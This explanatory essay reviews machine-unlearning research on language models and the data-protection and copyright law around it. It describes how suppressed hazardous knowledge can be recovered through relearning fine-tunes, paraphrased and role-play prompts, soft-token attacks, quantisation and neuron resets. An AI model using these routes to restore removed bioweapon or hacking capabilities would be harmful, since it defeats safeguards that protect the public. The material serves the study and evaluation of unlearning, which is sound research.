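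Li and colleagues' own method, CUT (also known as RMU), fine-tunes a model on biology papers and on hacking-related documents from GitHub. It compares the model's internal activity for the prompts "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", then uses the difference to push activity on the dangerous texts towards the novice's, while keeping activity on Wikipedia articles steady. On a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

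WMDP doesn't include a retrained model for comparison. A model trained without the dangerous papers might still reason from ordinary biology and score above 25%, the score expected from guessing. If so, an unlearned model that only guesses has lost more than data deletion would remove. That isn't a fault if the aim is safety, and Li and colleagues say they want to remove a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples. They didn't try to remove knowledge of chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability, and comparison with a retrained model couldn't have settled that question.

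They also suggest keeping the unrestricted model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. That is a reasonable way to handle a dangerous ability. But if a company kept the old model for approved users after the photographer's request, it wouldn't have deleted her photos.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for removing what a model knows about 200 famous people. Each method gets only the model and a person's name, without a forget set or retain set, because nobody could realistically find every passage that taught the model about, say, Stephen King. One solution the paper proposes is to have the model write about him and use that text as a forget set.

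The benchmark has 13,131 prompts about the 200 people. More than half of these prompts are meant to trick the model, for example by asking it to play a role or by reversing the question. Another 11,379 prompts cover closely related subjects, to detect side effects. A model scores better the less its answers about the 200 people overlap with the correct ones. Jin and colleagues found that trick questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences could bring out facts that direct questions no longer did.

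### A narrower meaning for the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely listed forget set, with a retrained model as the reference. They sort the other aims that researchers call unlearning into five overlapping groups. They would not call WMDP or RWKU a test of unlearning because, in their terms, WMDP measures how far a method suppresses a capability, and RWKU measures how well the suppression of knowledge survives different prompts.

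| Aim | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing outputs | Makes chosen answers less likely | Gradient ascent on the forget set |
| Obscuring internal representations | Disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen subjects | CUT |
| Editing knowledge | Replaces one answer with another | Fine-tuning on altered facts |
| Refusal | Trains the model to decline | "I don't know" |
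| Intervening at inference time | Leaves the parameters alone and controls the running system | Filters on questions and answers |

Each of these aims requires someone to write a policy on what the model should forget and what it may keep. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. When the forget set is a list of training data, the behaviour of a model retrained without that data settles all such questions.

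Yoon and colleagues use a mathematics example to show why withholding answers isn't enough for data deletion. A company improves its model's mathematics by training it, without permission, on worked solutions that another company's model wrote. When the company later has to make the model unlearn the solutions, it could train the model to refuse every problem in that dataset. The model would then pass a test limited to those problems, but it would still use its new skill on others. A model retrained without the solutions would have that skill only if it had learned it from the remaining data.

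Deleting data can therefore be a larger change than removing a behaviour. If the listed examples were the main source of a general ability, a company that deletes them properly has to give up that ability, even if it is useful. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing the model on new problems and comparing its results with those of a retrained model. Where retraining is not feasible, one substitute they suggest is the last version of the model saved before training on the disputed data began.

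Yoon and colleagues also answer the objection that, if the danger is exposure, it is enough for the model not to answer. They agree that this can be enough for controlling outputs, but say it doesn't establish that the data's influence is gone. Another objection is that a retrained model may invent answers about subjects it no longer knows, or repeat a deleted fact that it also learned elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues accept both as normal results of removing only the listed data. Someone who wants the model to stay silent about a fact that permitted sources also contain is asking for a policy on outputs.

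Other objections concern the word "unlearning". In ordinary speech, "making a model forget" covers all these aims. Yoon and colleagues don't dispute their value, but object that a shared name suggests a shared guarantee. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each had its own standard of evidence.

That concession mostly settles their disagreement with Triantafillou and colleagues over the word, but they still differ over whether behaviour removal can have a retrained reference. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition provides one, *A*(*D*∖*G*). This works well for a poisoned dataset, because the tampering determines *G*. For Stephen King or hacking, somebody has to choose *G*, and Yoon and colleagues are right that the choice is a matter of policy.

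### What the model should answer afterwards

A developer must also decide what should replace the forgotten answer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual choices with the answers a retrained model would give. Training a model to refuse is exactly right only if the retrained model would refuse. Training it to guess uniformly is right only if the retrained model would have no preference among the answers. Making certain answers less likely is right only if the retrained model would hardly ever give them.

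Suppose a forgotten news article says that a bridge opened in 1932, and a guidebook in the retain set says the same. A model retrained without the article might still answer "1932" with a probability of 60%. A method that forces this below 5% differs from the retrained model by at least 55 percentage points. In general, if the retrained model gives the suppressed answers a total probability ρ, and the method limits them to α, the two models differ by at least ρ − α. The developer can reduce this error by suppressing fewer answers, but then the forgotten material may reappear in a paraphrase.

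Uniform guessing is a particularly bad target for corrupted data, because after unlearning the model should classify a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog. Goel and colleagues tested a method that makes the model's outputs random on the identified pictures, and it did poorly with both the white patch and the swapped labels.

There is a good case for having models refuse questions about sensitive facts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that methods which only suppress an answer give the developer no control over what replaces it. Some of the models they tested produced gibberish, and others made up damaging answers to a question about a singer.

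A refusal also has to work for every way of asking for the fact, without blocking related questions. Peleg and colleagues tested this with 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster. After unlearning with RMU, a model with 3 billion parameters revealed 8% of them when asked directly. When they reversed the questions, for example by asking which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, it revealed 96%. Their own method, which trains the model to refuse, reduced both figures to zero, while accuracy on questions it should still answer fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%.

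For data deletion, though, refusing a question that a model retrained without the data would answer is an error. The refusal may also reveal that somebody wanted the subject removed.

Cong and colleagues try to recover the retrained model's answers directly. For a question *q* and a possible answer *y*, they define the forget set's contribution as

Δ(*y*, *q*) = ln *p*_original(*y* | *q*) − ln *p*_retrained(*y* | *q*)

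If the original model gives "1932" a probability of 90% and the retrained model gives it 60%, Δ is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Δ is negative for an answer that becomes more likely after retraining. Anyone who knew Δ for every answer could subtract it from the original model's log probabilities and get the retrained model's log probabilities exactly.

Δ can't be known without retraining, so their system, EASE, estimates it with two small assistant models. The first is trained on the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it, and the second on only those retained examples. As the original model chooses each token, EASE subtracts a multiple of the first assistant's scores and adds back a multiple of the second's to preserve answers that the retained data support.

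Cong and colleagues tested methods for making a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, comparing each method's truth ratios with those of a retrained model. The divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for the next closest method and 0.268 for another common method. The margins of error for EASE and the next closest method overlap, so EASE's lead over that method is uncertain.

Some of their other scores reward methods for forgetting more than the retrained model does. One test used 232 questions, each about one forgotten and one retained author, with a combined measure of withholding information about the first and preserving information about the second. EASE scored 0.190 and the retrained model scored 0.172. Another method also beat the retrained model. Since the retrained model is the target, this measure can't show how close a method comes to it.

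EASE also leaves the original model in place, with everything it learned from the forget set, and uses it to compute every answer. Yoon and colleagues would class it as an inference-time intervention. Even if its corrections were perfect, it would meet only a behavioural specification, because the original parameters would be unchanged.

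## Models with the same outputs but different removal procedures

A model can answer exactly as a retrained one would even though the deleted material is still easy to recover. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, in which they briefly train the unlearned model on the removed material and measure how fast the knowledge returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues ran this test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) on models that gave nearly the same outputs but had been trained from different starting points.

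### Two students of one teacher

Lee and colleagues used small models so that it was practical to train the retrained model too. The first experiment aimed to remove Korean from an original model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The retrained model had the same design but trained only on the English half. In the second experiment, models with 300 million parameters trained on arithmetic problems and English text, and the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Because the forget set covered a whole language or a whole kind of problem, data deletion and behaviour removal had practically the same target.

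Lee and colleagues then trained two more models to imitate the retrained one through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to give every possible next token the same probability as a "teacher" model. One student began as a copy of the original model, and the other began with random parameters. The researchers trained both on the full mixture of text, including the Korean or the multiplication problems, until their predictions almost matched the teacher's.

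Finally, they trained the teacher and both students on the forget set for 500 steps. In the language experiment, that was about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's training data. They repeated the training with ten step sizes and, at each point in training, took the best result an attacker could have achieved.

The student that began as the original model relearned much faster than the teacher in both experiments and at every step size. The student that began with random parameters relearned at close to the teacher's speed. The teacher also improved with training, as any model would, so the test compares how fast a student regains the ability with how fast a model that never had it learns it.

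### Why identical outputs are not enough

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and outputs *u*·*v*·*x* for an input *x*. The deleted example has the input 1 and the answer 4, and the original model fits it with *u* = 4 and *v* = 1. An engineer unlearns the example by setting *v* to 0. A model that never trained on the example might have *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0. Both models output 0 for every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them.

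An attacker trains each of them on the deleted example, with the loss ½(*uv* − 4)². The gradient for *v* is (*uv* − 4)·*u*, and *u* doesn't move in the first step because *v* is zero. With a step size of 1/16, the results are:

- Unlearned model: *v* = (1/16) · 4 · 4 = 1, so the output is 4 · 1 = 4.
- Model that never trained on the example: *v* = (1/16) · 4 · 0.1 = 0.025, so the output is 0.1 · 0.025 = 0.0025.

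The unlearned model has the right answer after one step, while the other model has reached only 0.21 after ten. The speed depends on *u*. The engineer did not change the value that the deleted example had given *u*, and that value did not show in any output.

So a behavioural specification would not control relearning even if inspectors could test every possible input. In practice, inspectors test only some inputs, and the students in the experiment matched their teacher closely but not perfectly.

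### Distilling into a damaged copy

A developer who needs to unlearn something rarely has a retrained model to use as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore tried distilling from models unlearned with three ordinary, quick methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, MaxEnt pushes the model towards uniform guessing on the forget set, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set.

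All three unlearned models relearned quickly. When Lee and colleagues distilled each one into a student with random parameters, the student relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and these contain little information about Korean if the teacher's answers in Korean are mostly guesses.

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. Its teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its score on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% and 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student's resistance depends on how well the unlearning method used on the teacher separated the two kinds of problem.

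Training a student from scratch takes about as many steps as training the original model did. To save some of them, Lee and colleagues designed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · *N*

where *N* is a fresh set of random parameters, α sets how much of the old model to give up, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 2 and a random draw of 0.5 give 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.83. Most of the damage at these settings comes from shrinking the old parameters. With α and β both at 1, nothing of the old model is left. The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher until the damaged copy has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

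They measured robustness on a scale where 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as retraining:

robustness = (*P*_UNDO − *P*_unlearned) / (*P*_retrained − *P*_unlearned)

Here *P* is performance on the forgotten material after the relearning test. Suppose accuracy on multiplication after relearning is 80% for the unlearned model, 35% for the UNDO model and 20% for the retrained one. The score is then (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75.

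More damage made the models more robust but took more computation to repair. For Korean, robustness increased roughly in proportion to computation, and even a damage level of α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only when α reached about 0.55. At its strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

That is a modest saving for a method whose purpose is to avoid retraining. UNDO saves more on sorting the data. Retraining without Korean requires finding all the Korean in the pretraining data, whereas UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of that data and could distil on the rest without sorting it. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that take less computation to run, and they could unlearn before distilling with little extra work.

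The results were less clear on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and tried to remove the hazardous knowledge that the WMDP questions test. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little, since they used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

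### Recovery by questioning

An attacker who can't train the model can still vary the questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this recovers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after it had learned about TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned some of them. Microsoft Research, where some of the researchers work, presented the study in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

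One study compared the forget quality of six unlearning methods, which measures how well a model's answers match a retrained model's. Two of the methods add material to the prompt without changing the parameters, and their forget quality fell below 0.01 when there were 20 authors to forget. The other four fine-tune the model. Three of them scored above 0.91 on every forget set, and the fourth, RMU, scored between 0.47 and 0.77.

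Only the four fine-tuning methods went on to the recovery test, which used 40 questions about two authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight ways, changing its wording, framing or format, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality (two authors) | Recovery rate |
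|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO came closest to a perfect match on the ordinary questions, yet about three quarters of the answers were still recoverable from it. But Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues didn't question a retrained model in the same way, so the table doesn't show how much of each recovery rate comes from the deleted data.

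A retrained model would not have scored zero, because some of the answers are easy to guess and the judging model made mistakes. The paper's main example of a recovery is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven, and in two of the other three, the judge had counted an invented answer as a recovery. In one of these, the unlearned model's answer was that Al-Kuwaiti's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The judge gave this answer 0.74, although the correct occupations were florist and game developer.

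But guessing can't explain everything. After NPO, the model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. A model never trained on that sentence would almost certainly not produce it. So the unlearned models kept some of the deleted material, even if the true amount is lower than the table suggests.

Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages recovered only 2.95%. That test left out the original model, so a Llama model of this size may have answered poorly in those languages even before unlearning.

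These failures are easier to repair than the one Lee and colleagues found. They appeared without any further change to the models' parameters, so a behavioural specification with a wider range of questions would have detected them.

### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

Someone who has the parameters can also look for the knowledge directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that developers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

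*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to the guessing rate of 25% when they had to choose among the letters A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) makes the related point that multiple-choice tests can obscure what a model writes when it answers freely.

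Each model had about 460,000 neurons, units that each compute one number from the numbers in the previous layer. In a few of the models, the researchers reset a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers ranked first again. This restores a little of the original model, but a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the answers to questions about a whole field. It is more plausible that they had been blocking answers stored elsewhere.

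According to 凤凰网, the methods suppressed answers in two main ways. With gradient ascent, NPO and two others, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the model's layers and then drop in the ranking just before the output. With the methods that looked most successful on the letter test, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the model's computation. Two methods had shifted the model's internal activity in a single direction on cybersecurity questions. Subtracting that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

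Unlearned knowledge can sometimes return without a search. Lee and colleagues cite research on how unlearning can fail after quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. Suppose unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so rounding to one decimal place undoes the change. Rounding adds no information about the deleted data, so any knowledge that returns must already have been in the unlearned model.

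One response is to define forgetting by a model's internal activity instead of its outputs. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, do this for classifiers. Let *Z* be the activity in the last layer before the output, and let *Z*′ be that activity after it has passed through an extra function that they train. They require

*I*(*Z*′; *X*_f) = 0

where *X*_f is an input from the forget set and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means that *Z*′ reveals nothing about which forgotten input the model received. A second condition keeps the information about the retained data.

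A definition of unlearning based on one layer's activity requires more than retraining would achieve, since a model retrained without one cat photo still responds to that photo as it does to other cat photos. It also requires less, because it can be met by adding a function on top of the original parameters without changing them. As with a definition based on outputs, anyone who has the files can then remove the function and recover the original model.

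### Leftover traces or related knowledge

A model might relearn deleted material quickly because it knows something similar, just as a Spanish speaker picks up Portuguese quickly without ever having known it. In that case, the speed of relearning is weak evidence about whether any trace of the deleted data remains. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a supposedly forgotten fact may also persist through other facts correlated with it. If a model could work out the fact from data it was allowed to keep, a model retrained on that data could do so too.

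A test may also supply the answer it is looking for. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that testers put as little information as possible into a model while they examine it. The soft token attack is an extreme case of adding information. The attacker replaces words in the prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts them until the model produces a chosen text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this can draw any information out of a model, so recovering deleted text this way doesn't show whether the model had kept it.

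The best way to answer these objections is to give a retrained model the same test, as Lee and colleagues did. In their arithmetic experiment, the retrained model could already add and subtract, so it had any help those skills give in learning multiplication. The student that began as the original model still learned faster. The other student had matched the same teacher but was no faster than the retrained model, so the first student's extra speed must have come from the original model's parameters.

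For a large model, the nearest substitute is one trained on filtered data, such as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Lee and colleagues use perfect filtering as their standard but consider it impractical for the huge datasets used to train large models. If the filter misses some documents, the reference model learns part of the subject from them and learns the rest sooner in later training, which would make a poor unlearning method look better than it is.

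Carefully chosen training data can also distinguish the two explanations without a retrained model. In a 2024 experiment that 凤凰网 recounts, attackers fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then tested them on other facts of the same kind that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, so neither related knowledge nor teaching during the test explains the recovery well.

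Even so, how fast a model relearns depends on the text used in the test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that when harmless text brings back forgotten material, similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. In one benchmark, the text with the least relevant topic worked about as well as the text with the most relevant one, and the two were about equally similar to the forgotten text in sentence structure. A tester who chooses text only by topic could miss a recovery that an attacker would find using different sentence structures.

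### A procedure or a wider end state

Lee and colleagues' main experiment can seem to support judging unlearning by its procedure. An auditor could have predicted which student would relearn faster just from knowing where each one had started, but not from their outputs alone.

But the students also ended with different parameters, and anyone who has those parameters can run the relearning test without knowing how the developer produced them. Relearning speed is a property of the finished model. The experiment therefore counts against behavioural specifications, but not against other end-state specifications.

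The (ε, δ) definition already covers relearning when it applies to parameters, because its guarantee extends to anything computed from them, including the result of further training. In the two-parameter example, the unlearned model would fail this definition because its *u* is 4, and no further training would be needed to show this.

Few developers can prove such a guarantee for a large network, so a more practical option is to widen the behavioural specification. The parties would agree on a list of things an attacker might do to a model, such as fine-tuning it on certain texts or rounding its parameters. For every item *T* on the list, they would require

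*d*(*T*(θᵤ), *T*(θᵣ)) ≤ ε

where θᵤ is the unlearned model, θᵣ is the retrained one, and *d* is the distance between their predictions. If the only item is "do nothing", this is an ordinary behavioural specification. Adding 500 steps of training on Korean would fail the student that began as the original model and might well pass the other one. The drawbacks are that somebody needs a retrained model, or a good substitute, and that the list covers only the attacks its writers thought of.

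A procedural specification can avoid the list by requiring the developer to start from random parameters and never use the forget set. As with SISA, this leaves no trace for an attacker to recover. But neither the successful student nor UNDO would satisfy that rule. The student trained on the Korean text to match the retrained model's predictions, and UNDO starts from a damaged copy of a model that had learned Korean. Both can relearn Korean about as slowly as a retrained model, so the rule would reject models with no measurable advantage in relearning.

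A looser rule, "unlearn, damage, then distil", would allow UNDO but wouldn't guarantee much resistance to relearning. A developer could follow it with α = 0.1 and get a model that relearns far sooner than one made with α = 0.8. The initial unlearning method also matters. An auditor can rely on checking a developer's settings only after relearning tests, with a retrained model as the baseline, have shown which settings work.

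## What data protection and copyright law ask for

Legislators wrote most deletion duties with databases in mind, where erasing a record means removing a row. A company with a trained model has to work out how those duties apply to the model, and a regulator has to decide what to accept as proof of compliance.

### The right to erasure

In the European Union, the main duty comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives a person the right to obtain from the controller "the erasure of personal data concerning him ...". The controller is the organisation that decides how to use the data. The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis. *Right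 of deletion*, from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, reproduces these grounds. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims.

Article 17 sets a result and a deadline but no method, so it is closer to specifying unlearning by its result than by its procedure. It doesn't mention models. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that unlearning researchers often assume Article 17 covers models, but lawyers and regulators are still debating whether it does.

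If it does, retraining without the person's data is the strongest answer a company can give. In the law review article *Forget Me Not?* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that a model equivalent to one trained without the data would satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the right. They also warn that traces may remain even when a model meets this benchmark. The two claims are compatible only if the warning is about models that match a retrained one in behaviour alone.

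They don't think an output filter satisfies the right to erasure, because the data stay in the parameters. An audited deletion would give the company a defensible record, but they expect regulators to find a breach if the model can still produce, say, the person's exact home address.

A retrained model could fail that test. Suppose Alice asks a company to delete a forum post that contains her address, and the address also appears in a property listing that nobody has found. A model retrained without the post might still give the address. It would exactly match the retrained reference for a forget set containing only the post, but that set was too small, because Article 17 covers personal data about Alice wherever it appears.

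Choosing the right forget set can be difficult. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should cover family photos, or photos with that person in the background. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, adds that people write the same address in many different ways.

Time is another difficulty. Under the GDPR, a controller normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. Hutson and colleagues suggest that regulators might let companies collect requests and handle them at the next scheduled retraining. Gray and Smith report that some researchers at the meeting doubted this would work, because developers may increasingly update an existing base model instead of training a new one from scratch.

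European regulators made erasure a joint enforcement priority in 2025. According to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, 32 authorities reviewed 764 controllers, and nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, published the results in February 2026. It rated overall compliance "average" and made non-binding recommendations on seven recurring problems (EDPB, 2026). Hutson and colleagues write that authorities have not yet given definitive guidance on how complete forgetting must be in trained models.

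### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR covers only personal data. If a model is anonymous, the regulation doesn't apply to it, and it contains nothing that anyone could ask the company to erase. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that every model is anonymous because it stores parameters instead of records. For each person whose data the developer used in training, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

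- that somebody could extract her personal data directly from the model
- that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They must also consider what would happen if the model leaked.

The test applies to each person, so a low average risk isn't enough. Suppose an attacker can reliably extract ten people's phone numbers from a model trained on data about a million people. The average risk is one in 100,000, but the model fails the test because those ten people are almost certain to be exposed.

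This is an end-state specification, but it differs from retrain equivalence. A model retrained without Alice's data may still output Bob's phone number, in which case it isn't anonymous. Conversely, when the curator adds a little noise to the mean of a million records, the published number reveals almost nothing about any one of them. It would probably count as anonymous even if she left it unchanged after a deletion request, though she would still have to erase the record from her files.

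An output filter can't establish anonymity by itself. It makes personal data harder to obtain through queries, but the EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model. Regulators may accept less testing for a model only employees can use than for one open to the public.

Although the test concerns the finished model, much of the evidence concerns how the developer made it. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at how the developer chose its sources and filtered the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, any audits, and tests against known attacks, including membership inference. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. If the documentation doesn't let a regulator confirm that the measures worked, the regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer with poor records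 could therefore be in breach even if nobody can extract anything from its model.

A company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and the interests of the people concerned don't override it. Elsewhere in the opinion, the EDPB lists safeguards that can help a company meet this condition, including output filters and techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training. A company can therefore use a filter to help justify running a model that contains personal data, but not to show that the model contains none.

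The opinion also covers a company that unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then makes the model anonymous. If the company can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to that use and that the unlawful training should not affect it. The company could then keep the model, though it could still be fined for the training.

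### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been stricter about models built on improperly obtained data. Hutson and colleagues describe its 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo app that had developed facial recognition with photos it kept unlawfully. The company had to delete the photos and "any models or algorithms" it had developed with them, and document the deletion. In 2022, the Justice Department obtained a similar settlement from the weight-management company Kurbo. Kurbo had to destroy models derived from children's personal information and submit compliance reports, and it and its parent company had to pay $1.5 million.

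These orders specify a procedure. The company must destroy particular files and show that it did so, and it can't defend itself by proving that nobody could extract a photo from the model. Suppose the curator obtained the 8 by deception. She can subtract it from her old sum and divide by three, or she can average 2, 4 and 6 from scratch. Both methods give 4, but only the first uses a number that included the 8. On a literal reading, an order to delete everything developed with the 8 covers the first result but not the second.

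That distinction makes little sense as privacy protection but more sense as a way to stop a company from profiting from a violation. Unlawfully obtained photos may have made a model more accurate even if the model reveals none of them. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, whose work Hutson and colleagues discuss, objects that deleting a whole model over a tiny share of its data can be grossly disproportionate. He would have courts weigh the company's culpability, how much the data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy is available.

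European regulators can order deletion too, but the EDPB puts more emphasis on proportionality. A regulator can order a company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. When deciding, the regulator may consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

| Duty | What the provider has to show | Does a model equivalent to a retrained one meet it? | Does an output filter? | Does an audited deletion? |
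|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure under Article 17, if it covers models | The person's data are gone | Probably, if the forget set includes all her data | Probably not | Only if the procedure removes the data's influence |
| Anonymity under Opinion 28/2024 | Nobody can reasonably obtain anyone's training data | Not by itself, because other people's data may remain | Not by itself | It is useful evidence, but not enough |
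| FTC deletion order | The company has destroyed the data and models | Only if the company trained it afresh | No | Yes |

### Two aims that policymakers often combine

Cooper and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating removing data and suppressing outputs as the same aim. Suppressing outputs leaves the information in the model, so it won't satisfy a law that requires a company to remove training data. But even after the data is removed, the model may produce the same information from everything else it has learned. For example, a model retrained without a certain phone number can still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

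A user can also supply removed information in a prompt. Suppose a company retrains a model without a patient's records but keeps those of similar patients. Someone who enters her address and age may still get a correct guess about her health. If the other patients agreed to the use of their data, this may not breach a duty to delete, but it isn't what most people expect after a deletion. Similarly, if someone pastes a removed document into a prompt, the model can reason about it as if the company had never removed it.

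The problem is harder when the goal is to remove an ability. Cooper and colleagues note that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, and that even harmless answers can help someone who already has most of a recipe. They conclude that policymakers should ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, rather than demand perfect results or expect a model that can do "everything but X".

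They also think that technical methods are unlikely to improve much soon. Their argument doesn't depend on that forecast, since even a perfect method of removal would leave the model able to infer things from the remaining data. But "reasonable efforts" is a loose standard. Unless a regulator specifies what to remove or suppress and how to test it, a company could meet the standard by running a method that doesn't work.

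### Combining removal and suppression

Hutson and colleagues propose more specific orders that combine several methods. A company would use exact or certified unlearning for legally important deletions, and edits that take less computation, such as targeted fine-tuning, for narrower problems. It would also train with differential privacy and add filters to keep the material from resurfacing.

A settlement would name the permitted methods for removing data, require tests before and after removal, and set a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, it would have to delete part or all of the model, which gives it a reason to prepare for deletion before it starts training. The duty would also cover copies of the model and models distilled from it. Investigators would ask companies whether they can remove a person's data on request and, if not, why not.

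This specifies a procedure and also checks the result, which matters because some of the permitted methods are weak. Several models fine-tuned to forget something relearned it quickly, so a poor deletion could pass a test that consists only of questioning the model. A method such as SISA would provide the best evidence, because an auditor can repeat the retraining of one shard.

They argue for accepting suppression on grounds of proportionality. If retraining would be excessive for the harm involved, a filter can stop a disclosure within minutes and at little cost. They want the order to state that the filter meets a duty to control outputs, not a duty to delete, and to require tests of the remaining risk. Gray and Smith report that the researchers at the July 2025 meeting agreed that most developers were using filters and that none routinely used exact or approximate unlearning.

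Cooper and colleagues find a precedent in a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Google had to hide certain links from people in the EU who searched for a person's name, but it didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Its measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access through such searches. The comparison with a model is imperfect because a search engine links to pages that other people publish and may have a right to keep up, whereas a developer chose to train on the data and controls the resulting model.

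### Two complaints in copyright

An author might complain that a company trained a model on her novel without permission, or that the model reproduces passages from it. Both can involve copying under US law, but a court may treat them differently. A company can defend some copying as fair use, which courts decide case by case, considering factors such as whether the copying harms sales of the original. Cooper and colleagues note that in the closest earlier cases, courts accepted intermediate copies made to produce something new. Courts are less likely to accept an output that is substantially similar to the original, unless it parodies or comments on that work.

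If the complaint is about training, the remedy has to address what went into the model, and a filter that blocks quotations from the novel doesn't do that. The company would have to show that it retrained without the novel or used a method with an equivalent guarantee, and an auditor would need records of the data and the computation. The author could still seek damages for the earlier copying. If the training was fair use, however, the author has no right to have the novel removed.

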